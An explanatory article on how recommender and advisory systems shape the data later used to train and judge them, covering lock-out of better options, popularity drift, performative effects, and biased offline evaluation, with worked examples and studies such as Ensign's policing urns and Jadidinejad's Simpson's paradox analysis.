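# Feedback loops between AI advice and the data used to evaluate it

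## What does it mean for advice to shape the data it is judged by?

A feedback loop forms when a system's advice influences the data used to evaluate that advice. The most familiar examples are recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or suggestions a person sees. The problem also arises in other advisory systems, such as chatbots that answer health questions and clinical tools that estimate a patient's risk. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop in recommenders as one in which people's choices determine the data that train the system, and the system's output influences what people choose next. The loop also affects evaluation because operators usually draw their test data from those same choices.

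KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of American adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. A chatbot's operator can most easily judge the advice by what users clicked, how they rated the answer and what happened to them later. All of this evidence comes from people who had already received the advice.

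### One turn of the loop

For example, an app might offer tips to people who sleep badly. When a person opens it, the app scores each tip on its list and displays the one with the highest score. The person follows the tip or ignores it, sleeps well or badly, and perhaps taps a thumbs-up the next morning. The app stores a row with the person, the tip, the date and the response. Later the engineers train the next version on most of these rows and test it on the rest. That version then picks tips for the next people who open the app.

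Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same cycle in three parts: users generate data, a model learns from the data, and the model makes suggestions to users. They stress that the data are observational rather than experimental. The data reflect what the system happened to show and what people responded to, and nobody designed them to test which advice works.

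Missing entries in the data matter as much as recorded ones. In their primer *Recommender Systems*, Castells and Jannach (2023) note that most current research in the field uses implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as views and purchases, instead of star ratings. Such data usually contain a 1 where a person did something and nothing elsewhere. In the sleep app, a missing thumbs-up for a tip could mean that the person tried it and slept badly, saw it and ignored it, or never saw it.

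Exposure means that a given person saw a given suggestion, and propensity is the probability that the deployed system would show it to them. Closed-loop data are the ratings and clicks people gave while the system controlled exposure. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) contrasts these with open-loop data, which are collected by showing people random items so that the system doesn't influence which items they rate. In Yahoo! R3, one of a few public datasets of this kind, users rated songs drawn at random. Most services avoid showing random suggestions because they are mostly bad and users notice.

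Engineers use the stored rows to both train and test the model, so the same imbalance affects both. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) points out that feedback on recommended items skews what the model learns when it enters the training data, and skews the evaluation when it enters the test set. A test set skewed in the same way as the training data is poorly suited to revealing that skew. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline tests that never updated the model, so those studies could not have observed what happens after a model is retrained on feedback shaped by its own recommendations.

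### Scoring a system on records and on live users

Offline evaluation scores a new system on recorded data without showing its suggestions to anyone. Evaluators usually hide part of the record, often a fifth or less, train the system on the rest, and check how highly it ranks the hidden items that people chose or liked. An A/B test is a live experiment in which the operator randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one, without telling them which they have, and compares a measure such as clicks, sales or retention, typically over several weeks.

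Castells and Jannach distinguish offline from online evaluation by timing. Offline test data exist before the new system makes its recommendations, while online data come afterwards from the people who receive those recommendations. Companies generally use offline scores to choose the few candidates they test live, because live tests are slow and may annoy customers. But offline and online comparisons often agree weakly or not at all, which Castells and Jannach describe as an open problem. The feedback loop is one possible reason among several for this disagreement.

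### Two tips for insomnia

In an invented example of what can go wrong, the sleep app has 1,000 users with insomnia. It shows tip A to 900 of them, and helps 50% of that group. It shows tip B to the other 100, and helps 60%. The two groups have the same kind of insomnia, and only users who sleep better give a thumbs-up, which all of them do.

Tip A collects 450 thumbs-up and tip B collects 60. Ranking by totals puts tip A far ahead even though it is the worse tip and every rating is truthful.

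An offline test can look more rigorous and still repeat the mistake. Suppose the engineers hide a fifth of the 510 thumbs-up, about 90 for A and 12 for B, and count how many of them each candidate system would have matched. A candidate that recommends A to everybody matches 90 of the 102, while one that recommends B to everybody matches 12. Yet tip A would help 500 of the 1,000 users, and tip B would help 600. Jadidinejad and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a new system scores higher because it resembles the old one.

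With this little data, the repair looks easy. Dividing thumbs-up by exposures gives 50% for A and 60% for B, which ranks them correctly. Inverse propensity weighting extends the same idea to records in which each person had a different chance of seeing each tip. Open-loop data would also show that B is better. If each tip were shown to 500 people chosen at random, A would get 250 thumbs-up and B 300. An A/B test would favor B too, since 500 users on the current mixture would give 255 thumbs-up and 500 users shown only B would give 300.

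All of these repairs assume that a thumbs-up means the person slept better because of the tip. Dividing by exposures also assumes that the two groups are alike, but a working recommender gives people different tips because it has recorded differences between them.

### Three faults that look alike in the record

**The system determines what gets rated.** This is the fault in the example as it stands, where tip B loses because few people saw it. If the next version shows everyone the tip with the largest total, tip B will get no more ratings, and the record will never contain the evidence that could change that result. Simulations often show a related drift towards popular items.

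Users also shape the data by choosing what to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) illustrates this with a simplified example. Horror lovers rate every horror film 5 and every romance 1, romance lovers do the reverse, and both groups rate dramas 3. People mostly rate films they like, so few of the low ratings are recorded. A model that predicted a 5 for every horror film and every romance would look nearly perfect on the recorded ratings, but it would be off by four points whenever it recommended a horror film to a romance lover.

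**The advice changes the rating or the outcome.** Suppose the app puts a "most helpful" badge on tip A because of its 450 thumbs-up. Of the 450 people whom tip A failed, 30% defer to the badge and tap thumbs-up anyway. Those 135 extra ratings bring the total to 585 out of 900, or 65%. Tip A now beats tip B on the rate as well as the total, so dividing by exposures no longer helps.

The badge might instead improve sleep itself. Perhaps people who trust a tip worry less in bed, and 135 of those 450 really do sleep better. The log is the same, 585 out of 900, but the ratings are now true. They measure the combined effect of tip A and its badge. Tip B might do even better with a badge, but nobody has tried that.

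A performative effect is a change in outcomes caused by people acting on a prediction or a piece of advice. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces concern about such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Later scholars answered that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, provided that outcomes vary continuously with the forecast. For example, a sleep tip might work for 40% of people who hear no forecast, and for a fraction 0.4 + 0.2*p* of people who are told it will work with probability *p*. If an app announces 50%, exactly 50% of its users will sleep better. The forecast is accurate, but it has also raised the success rate by ten percentage points, so an accurate record doesn't prove that the forecaster had no influence on the outcomes.

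A prediction can also make itself less accurate. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of traffic predictions, which can be self-negating because drivers who hear of a jam may avoid the road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, also covers both self-fulfilling forecasts and forecasts that become inaccurate because they were published. If the sleep app's warning of a bad night persuades someone to skip their evening coffee and they then sleep well, the warning may be recorded as an error.

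**The rating measures how much people like a tip, not how much it helps them.** Suppose tip A is a warm bath and tip B is a strict rising time with less time in bed. People give a thumbs-up to what they enjoy, whether or not it helps them sleep, so 70% do so for A and 40% for B. If A is shown 900 times and B 100 times, the log records 630 thumbs-up for A and 40 for B. This problem doesn't require a feedback loop, and showing the tips at random wouldn't fix it, because the ratings would still measure enjoyment rather than sleep.

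The table puts the cases side by side. The badge stays on tip A in the random groups.

| What happens | Logged thumbs-up, A / B (900 and 100 shown) | Thumbs-up in random groups of 500, A / B | People helped in those groups, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone helped taps, nobody else does | 450 / 60 | 250 / 300 | 250 / 300 |
| The badge draws extra taps | 585 / 60 | 325 / 300 | 250 / 300 |
| The badge makes tip A work better | 585 / 60 | 325 / 300 | 325 / 300 |
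| People tap for what they enjoy | 630 / 40 | 350 / 200 | 250 / 300 |

Real insomnia treatment is somewhat like this. In *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia*, Furukawa, Sakata and colleagues (2024) pooled 241 randomised trials with 31,452 participants to estimate what each part of the therapy contributes. They list sleep restriction and stimulus control among the components that are probably beneficial. Sleep restriction at first limits time in bed to a person's average sleep plus 30 minutes, and the rules of stimulus control include getting up when you cannot sleep. They do not list sleep hygiene education, which is general advice about diet, exercise, light and noise. They rated only 9% of the trials as having a low risk of bias.

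Patients also often find sleep restriction challenging and may resist shorter nights in bed for fear of daytime sleepiness, according to *The Adherence Conundrum of Sleep Restriction Therapy for Insomnia*. Doctors more often recommend sleep hygiene education, which is gentler. In *Treatment strategies for insomnia in Japanese primary care physicians' practice*, a web survey, it had an average frequency score of 6.4 for trouble falling asleep, compared with 2.9 for both sleep restriction and stimulus control. Physicians interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on Implementing Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* described the same habit and frequently doubted that sleep hygiene advice was enough by itself. A system that learned from what doctors usually recommend, or from what patients enjoy, could easily end up recommending the weaker treatment.

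Surveys of chatbot users have the same limitation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) is a Pew Research Center report on a June survey of 3,488 US adults. It found that nearly all who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. This measures perceived help, and the result would look much the same whether or not the users' health had improved.

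### Pagan and colleagues' classification

Researchers have sorted feedback loops more finely than this. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions and distinguished five loops according to the part of the process that a decision alters:

- A sampling loop changes who turns up. Non-native speakers who get poor results from a speech recogniser stop using it, and the recogniser then receives even less of their speech.
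- An individual loop changes the person, as when a news feed shifts a reader's opinions.
- A feature loop changes what the system observes about the person, such as a credit score or a viewing history, whether or not the person has changed.
- A machine-learning model loop changes which cases enter the training or test data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan.
- An outcome loop changes the result before anyone records it. A high interest rate, imposed because a borrower looks risky, makes default more likely.

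Sampling and model loops fall under the fault where advice decides what gets rated, and individual and outcome loops fall under the fault where it changes what happens. Feature loops can fall under either, depending on why the observation changed. Measuring liking in place of benefit has no loop of its own in the scheme. It is closest to what Pagan and colleagues call measurement bias, a mismatch between a recorded proxy and the thing it stands for. Feature and outcome loops can make that mismatch larger or smaller. Pagan and colleagues use "open loop" to mean a system without feedback, whereas in recommender research it refers to showing items at random.

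In one simulation of a recommender with two groups of users, feedback corrected errors in some conditions and created them in others. The system at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature loop kept updating each user's record with new clicks, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had almost disappeared. This correction depended on clicks accurately reflecting interest. When each recommendation instead raised the chance of a click by 20%, and each omission lowered it by 20%, an initially unbiased model drifted until its predictions were off by about 0.2, too high for the more interested group and too low for the other.

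## Why does a system that learns from its own suggestions drift towards what is popular?

A suggestion that a system shows early collects responses early, and those responses make the system more likely to show it again. If the system always shows the suggestion with the best record, it stops learning about the others, so good advice that gets poor responses at first may never be shown again.

### How the better tip gets shut out

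In the sleep app example, tip A helps 50% of people and tip B helps 60%. This time the app starts with no data. It tries each tip on two people, and from then on it shows everyone the tip with the higher observed success rate.

Tip B fails to help either of its first two users with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Tip A helps at least one of its first two with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both happen in 0.16 × 0.75 = 12% of runs. In those runs, B's success rate is zero and A's can never fall to zero because A already has a success, so the app never shows B again, however many people it advises.

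That 12% is a minimum. After the four trials, A leads outright in 24% of runs, and in half of those A has two successes and B has one. A's average then starts at 100% and sinks towards its true 50%. It eventually falls below B's observed 50%, and B gets another trial. But if B fails that trial, its rate drops to a third, and by then A's record may be so long that its average never falls that far and B is never tried again.

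Testing each tip on ten people instead of two helps less than one might expect. B fails with all ten in only about one run in 10,000, but it helps four or fewer in about 17% of runs, which puts its record below A's true rate. If A then takes the lead, the app returns to B only if A's average falls to B's recorded average.

When a tip's early record is too good, the app keeps showing it, and the extra responses bring its average down to the true value. When the early record is too bad, the app stops showing the tip, so the average stays wrong. Dividing thumbs-up by exposures, which fixed the simplest version of the example, does not help here, because B's record of 0 out of 2 is already a rate and the log contains nothing else about B.

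### Balls in an urn

Many systems are less strict than this and favour whatever has done well so far. The standard model of this self-reinforcing choice is the Pólya urn, which holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, so every draw makes its own colour more likely next time. The share of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with nine red and one black, the final share of red still varies from run to run, but it averages 90%.

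*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses urns to model software that sends police officers to places with a record of crime. In the simplest version, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, each represented by balls of a different colour. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides where the officer goes, and a new ball of that colour is added only if the officer comes across a crime there. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the system never learns this. The share of visits each neighbourhood gets in the long run is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting balls.

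When the neighbourhoods' crime rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, all the patrols end up in the one with more crime. Ensign and colleagues count this as a serious failure because they wanted patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean a split of roughly 48 to 52.

By the same mathematics, if the sleep app showed each tip with a probability proportional to its thumbs-up so far, it would eventually show the better tip, B, to everybody, because neither tip's chance ever reaches zero. But this would take a long time. Suppose the app starts from the earlier totals of 450 thumbs-up for A and 60 for B, and both totals grow at their expected rates. Since B's success rate is 6/5 of A's, B's total grows by a factor of *x*⁶ in the time that A's grows by *x*⁵. B starts 7.5 times behind, so it catches up when *x* = 7.5, by which point each tip has about 10.7 million thumbs-up.

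A result that is certain in the long run may therefore take longer to appear than a real service lasts. The same may be true of the policing result when crime rates are close. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues found that the whole force moved to the busier of two areas within 1,000 days. But the gap there was wider, at an estimated 3.69 incidents a day against 2.82, and each old record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day, which gave recent patrols more influence.

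They also let residents report crimes, which adds evidence that doesn't depend on where the officer went. When residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols. Its correct share is 56.7%, so the outside evidence stops the runaway but leaves a modest error. They assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but acknowledge considerable evidence against this. In the sleep app, outside evidence might come from people who heard about tip B from a friend and recorded how they slept.

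### When showing something changes how much people want it

In the examples so far, only the record becomes inaccurate, while the tips' success rates and people's tastes stay the same. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens if seeing an item also changes a person's interest in it, which is a performative effect. They give each person an interest score for every item, positive for liking and negative for disliking. They call the loop degenerate if those scores move arbitrarily far from where they began. In weak degeneracy, the scores keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between, while in strong degeneracy they eventually pass any given distance from their starting point and stay beyond it.

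In their simplest model, a person's interest in an item changes from *μ* to (1 + *k*)*μ* + *b* each time they see it. If *b* is zero and *k* is 0.1, an interest of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and grows without limit, while a dislike of −1 deepens in the same way. If *k* is −0.1, each showing removes a tenth of the interest, as when people tire of a song, and the interest fades to zero. In general, interest settles when *k* is between −2 and 0, grows or falls without limit when *k* is positive, and swings back and forth ever more widely when *k* is below −2.

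People's response to repetition determines whether the loop degenerates, and the recommender controls only the speed, by choosing how often to show each item. With random variation added, weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Even an interest that normally drifts back to its usual level meets this condition if it can stray any distance by chance. Strong degeneracy also requires that interest moves in steps of limited size and that, once it is extreme enough, each step pushes it further out by at least a fixed amount on average.

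Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it one way by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring it moved their interest the other way by the same amount. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both the display and the user's strongest interests to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Only random selection avoided this, though interests still drifted slowly.

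The recommender that drifted fastest was given advance information about which items were the most self-reinforcing. By design, it also collected the most clicks in the long run, so an evaluator who counted clicks would have ranked it first. A recommender given the user's exact current interests drifted second fastest, followed by two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift in the learning algorithms, but not in the two recommenders with perfect information.

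The simulated user has the reinforcement built in, so the simulation can show what would happen if people responded this way, but not whether they do. As Jiang and colleagues point out, nobody can observe a person's interest directly, so a real test would need a good substitute measure.

### Retraining makes simulated users more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and examines what they consume. In each interval, ten new items arrive and every user consumes one item they have not consumed before. Users can see on average 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they also favour items near the top of the list. A user will pick the tenth item only if it is worth about six times as much to them as the first.

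The authors compared six ways of ordering the list:

- by overall popularity;
- by matching the attributes of items to a user's tastes, known as content filtering;
- by patterns in the whole community's choices, using a technique called matrix factorisation;
- by what a user's social contacts consumed;
- at random;
- by the user's true preferences, an ideal that no real system could reach.

They tried two training schedules. In one, the system gathered data for 50 intervals, trained once, and ran for another 50. In the other, it gathered data for ten intervals and then retrained at each of the remaining 90. The paper gives the length of a simulation as 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

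The study measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users who each consumed ten items, four of them shared, score 4/16 = 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the study compared each pair's score with that pair's score under the ideal list.

When the system was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated training, their overlap rose above the ideal under every method except random ordering, and it kept rising without a matching gain in the value users got from what they consumed. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of their nearest neighbour tended to get less value. Among randomly paired users, ranking by popularity produced the most sameness and content filtering the least, though still more than the ideal.

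This fairly directly supports the claim that the loop itself does harm, since nobody's taste changes and the main difference between the schedules is how often the system learns from its own effects. However, a system that trained only once could recommend only items that existed at the time, so its influence may have faded for that reason too. The users' strong preference for the top of the list is also an assumption, although it was based on observed click rates and other assumptions gave similar results.

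### What people did when they could see what was popular

Simulated users do what their programmers decided, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts put real people in a comparable position in a 2006 experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

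Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. A song's market share among people who saw no counts served as the measure of its quality.

The experiment had two forms. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts could influence people's choices but not which songs they saw first. In the other, the site listed the songs from most to least downloaded, roughly as a very simple recommender would.

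In both forms of the experiment, popular songs got a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among people choosing independently, and unpopular songs got a smaller share. The most popular songs also differed from world to world, even though every world had the same songs and people were assigned to worlds at random. Sorting the list by popularity made success more unequal and harder to predict.

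Better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Rank was hardest to predict for middling songs, while market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, since a good song might win narrowly in one world and by a huge margin in another.

The experiment therefore suggests that popularity information can reorder fairly similar options and exaggerate the winner's lead, but seldom lifts a really poor option to the top. Advice may be more vulnerable to this effect than music. A listener can judge a song in a few minutes, while someone who follows a sleep tip may need weeks to find out whether it works, and even then can't compare it with the tip they didn't try.

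### When a better option recovers

*Leading the Herd astray* (2008) describes a later experiment in which the experimenters inverted the true popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants. It reports a self-fulfilling prophecy for most songs, whose false popularity became real over time. However, the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a better option can eventually overtake a more popular one. Even if many people follow the crowd, the better option becomes more popular when enough others choose it because it is best, since their choices give later people a reason to do the same.

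A small calculation shows how many independent users might be enough. Suppose some users of the sleep app copy the current leader, tip A, while the rest judge for themselves and 60% of them pick B. If one user in ten copies, B gets 54% of new choices and will eventually overtake A. If three in ten copy, B gets only 42% and never catches up. B can overtake A only if fewer than one user in six copies. This calculation assumes that independent users can tell which tip is better and are free to choose it. If the app displays only the leading tip, they can't choose B, so the app never records anyone preferring it.

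### More variety for each person, less for the crowd

Popular items can also take a larger share of all choices while each person's choices become more varied. For example, ten people might each eat only at a different favourite café until an app persuades them all to rotate among the same five. Each person then visits five cafés instead of one, but the other five cafés lose all their customers.

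In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) found this pattern in a simulation based on real visits in New York. The visit records came from the location service Foursquare and covered 1,083 people and 23,459 venues in 2012 and 2013. The researchers trained a recommender on the first 210 days, then simulated where people would go during the remaining 94. At each step a person followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the person returned to a familiar place or explored a new one, according to a standard model of human movement. The researchers retrained the recommender every week.

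The study measured concentration, both across the city and in each person's own visits, with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all venues receive the same number of visits and approaches 1 when one venue receives them all. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, individuals spread their visits more evenly under every algorithm tested. For the city as a whole, the result depended on the algorithm. With MultiVAE, a neural network that learns hidden patterns in people's visits, the coefficient rose by about 47%, to 0.70. With ItemKNN, which suggests places similar to those a person has already visited, it fell by about 7%, to 0.44.

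Mauro and colleagues explain the contrast by looking at where the new visits went. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of the links between people and venues in the historical data. Under MultiVAE with full adoption, it accounted for 57% of the links that came from first-time visits. This compares first visits with all earlier ones, so it may overstate the recommender's effect. Results for Tokyo were similar. The researchers call their work a what-if analysis and don't present it as evidence about real cities.

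Barlacchi and colleagues used a similar design for shopping and music. Using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm, they simulated two years of eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. On the Amazon data, one algorithm, SpectralCF, raised the Gini coefficient for items from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When the adoption rate under SpectralCF rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On the Last.fm data, concentration changed much less.

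When the researchers compared the end results at different adoption rates, they found a pattern like the one in New York, especially for individuals on Last.fm, who listened more evenly the more they relied on recommendations. But when they followed each simulation month by month, they found that individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

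The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because variety also fell when nobody adopted the recommendations. The recommender can't have caused that decline. A likelier cause is the model of unaided choice, which draws 40% of a person's options from what is popular overall and another 40% from what that person has chosen most before. The measure may also contribute, because it compares how often a person has consumed each item, and those counts tend to become less even as repeat purchases accumulate. The increase in collective concentration on Amazon is better evidence of the recommender's effect because it grew with adoption, though it slowed over time and seemed to be levelling off.

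### How strong is the loop outside simulations?

Part of the disagreement between simulations comes from inconsistent definitions. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and other online systems. Researchers had built 12 of the simulations independently, and each study of "filter bubbles" defined the term differently. The survey lists the simulations by Jiang and by Chaney under "filter bubbles", although Jiang's tracks how far a single person's interests move and Chaney's tracks how alike different people become. The survey also found little agreement about long-term effects on real users.

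*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviews the evidence from real people and platforms and divides the loop into three links. What people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Researchers have demonstrated each link in at least one setting. For example, bots that watch partisan videos receive more of them, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how people vote. People also tend to prefer material they agree with, though usually only slightly.

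But the measured effects tend to be small or to depend on the context, and the studies measure such different things that nobody can simply link their results. Stray and colleagues knew of no study that had demonstrated the complete loop in a real recommender. They also expect any such loop to reach a limit, because people have only so much time, also hear from friends and family, and use services that often build some variety into their lists. Averages could still hide large effects on a few people, or effects that build up over years.

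Their review, which is mainly about political beliefs and mental health, reports weak effects on what people think. That is evidence against the kind of runaway interest that Jiang and colleagues modelled. It is much weaker evidence against the lock-out in the sleep app, where the better tip loses because the app stopped showing it, even if nobody changes their mind.

Experiments on live services have also had mixed results on variety. According to the literature review by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations broadened what individuals explored while concentrating overall demand in some experiments, and narrowed individual choices in others. Lock-out is even harder to measure from ordinary records, because they contain almost no evidence of how well a tip that an app has dropped would have worked.

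## Why do one system's logs misjudge its rivals?

If an app has settled on the wrong tip, testing other systems on the stored responses may not reveal the mistake. As in the insomnia example, such a test favours systems that resemble the one that collected the data. A system that suggests a tip the user never saw scores a miss, even if that tip would have worked better.

Some recorded responses are to things people found by searching, browsing or following links rather than through a recommendation. But as Jadidinejad and colleagues point out, public datasets don't record enough to separate these responses from the ones that a recommendation prompted.

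### A score that rises while the algorithm stays the same

Viadeo, a professional social network based in Paris, let members list skills such as marketing on their profiles and suggested others to add. *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2014), an early account of the bias, examined how these suggestions affected offline scores. The test removed a random skill from a randomly chosen member's profile and checked whether an algorithm's five suggestions included the missing skill.

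Viadeo ran two recommendation campaigns, 330 and 430 days after it launched the feature. The researchers tracked two algorithms that each suggested the same five skills to everybody. One list held the skills that Viadeo recommended most around the time of the campaigns, and the other held the most common skills that it never recommended in that period. Although neither list changed, the score of the list that matched Viadeo's recommendations rose by more than 25%, and the score of the other fell by 33%.

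The score falls because each skill added to a profile makes the test less likely to remove any of the others. If a member has four skills and one of them is on the second list, the test removes that skill a quarter of the time. If the member then accepts one of Viadeo's suggestions, the profile has five skills and the test removes the same skill only a fifth of the time. The list's expected score for this member drops from 25% to 20%, although the member still has the skill and the list still includes it.

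According to *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015), the usual offline test tends to overestimate algorithms similar to the one in production and underestimate those that differ from it. An operator who deploys the winner and later repeats the test will tend to find that the winner has pulled further ahead. The researchers call this a "winner take all" situation, in which the algorithm that won the first test probably stays on top even if an unbiased test would rank it lower.

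Their remedy changes how often the test draws each skill. They recorded the frequencies from before the campaigns, then gave each skill *i* a weight *w*ᵢ to bring the later frequencies as close as possible to the earlier ones. The chance of drawing skill *i* from a profile is then *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of the weights of all the skills on that profile. In the example above, halving the weight of the newly accepted skill raises the older skill's chance from 20% to 1/4.5, or about 22%.

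To save computing time, the researchers adjusted only the skills whose frequencies had changed most. Twenty weights were enough to steady the score of the list that matched Viadeo's recommendations. The other list needed more, because its score had dropped when many other skills became more frequent, some only slightly.

The 2015 paper also tested the method on two collaborative filtering algorithms, which suggest skills that people with similar profiles have. The algorithms' scores fell sharply after the first campaign, and reweighting recovered only part of the loss. The campaigns had changed which skills appear together on a profile, and drawing skills at different rates can't undo that. The method also treats the profiles from before the campaigns as the correct reference. If the suggestions reminded members of skills they had, reweighting removes some changes that improved the data.

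### Four films out of 3,449

Jadidinejad and colleagues looked for this bias in the public datasets that researchers use to compare recommenders. They tested 104 models, mostly a dozen or so standard algorithms at different sizes, on four datasets:

- MovieLens, with about a million film ratings from 6,000 users;
- Netflix, with 607,000 film ratings from 10,000 users;
- Yahoo! R3, with 300,000 song ratings from 15,400 users;
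- Coat, with about 7,000 ratings of coats from 290 people.

They trained the models on 80% of the ordinary ratings, hid the other 20%, and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a success. Their measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a person liked are nearer the top of a model's list.

Their clearest example compares two models on MovieLens. Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) learns to rank items so that those a person has rated come before those they haven't. Weighted Matrix Factorisation (WMF) describes each user and film with a short list of numbers and gives some observations more weight than others. BPR scored 0.373 and WMF 0.369, a small but statistically significant difference.

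The researchers then estimated each film's propensity from its number of ratings and split the hidden ratings into two groups. The first group contained 197,600 ratings of 3,445 films, or 99% of the hidden ratings, and WMF led in it by 0.350 to 0.339. The second contained 2,418 ratings of four heavily exposed films, and BPR's lead there, 0.695 to 0.418, put it ahead overall.

Jadidinejad and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate it with a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of those with large ones. A less invasive procedure did worse in both groups, at 87% and 69%, but had the better overall rate, 83% against 78%, because doctors had used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat.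 Applying each treatment's success rates to the same mixture of patients puts surgery ahead, at about 83% against 78%.

Stratified evaluation makes the same correction to a recommender's score. It scores each group separately, then averages the results according to each group's share of the ratings:

stratified score = (share of less exposed × score there) + (share of heavily exposed × score there)

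For the MovieLens pair, this gives WMF 0.351 and BPR 0.344, which reverses the ordinary result.

The comparison with kidney stones is imperfect, however, because the two treatments had different mixtures of patients, whereas BPR and WMF were tested on the same hidden ratings. WMF would have won from the start if the ordinary score were a simple average over those ratings. But nDCG gives each user one score, with extra credit for the top of the list, and averages over users. Popular films often sit near the top, which probably explains why four of them counted for so much more than 1%. In a weighted average of the two groups, BPR takes the lead once the four films have about 4% of the weight.

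Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that any reasonable evaluation should prefer the model that does better on 99% of the ratings. That is plausible, but MovieLens users didn't rate randomly chosen films, so nobody can check which model would have served them better.

### Checking the order against random items

Yahoo! R3 and Coat do allow a check. In the Yahoo data, 5,400 users also rated ten randomly chosen songs each, and in Coat everyone rated 16 randomly chosen coats. Random selection spreads the ratings far more evenly. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2023) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.56 for the number of ratings per song when users chose what to rate, and 0.08 when the songs were random.

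The table gives one reversal from each dataset. Each cell shows the two models' scores in the order named. The abbreviations stand for standard algorithms. The most exposed group contains 4 films in MovieLens, 18 films in Netflix, 5 songs in Yahoo and 5 coats in Coat.

| Dataset and models | Ordinary test | Less exposed items | Most exposed items | Stratified score | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
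| MovieLens: BPR / WMF | 0.373 / 0.369 | 0.339 / 0.350 | 0.695 / 0.418 | 0.344 / 0.351 | no data |
| Netflix: MMMF / MF | 0.269 / 0.263 | 0.236 / 0.242 | 0.271 / 0.229 | 0.239 / 0.241 | no data |
| Yahoo: BPR / MF | 0.270 / 0.266 | 0.218 / 0.250 | 0.622 / 0.330 | 0.249 / 0.256 | 0.169 / 0.172 |
| Coat: GMF / SVD | 0.245 / 0.244 | 0.199 / 0.215 | 0.612 / 0.434 | 0.227 / 0.230 | 0.248 / 0.264 |

In both datasets with random ratings, the stratified score ranks the two models correctly and the ordinary test doesn't. But the researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, and on Yahoo the models differ by only 0.003 on random songs, so the comparison across all 104 models is better evidence.

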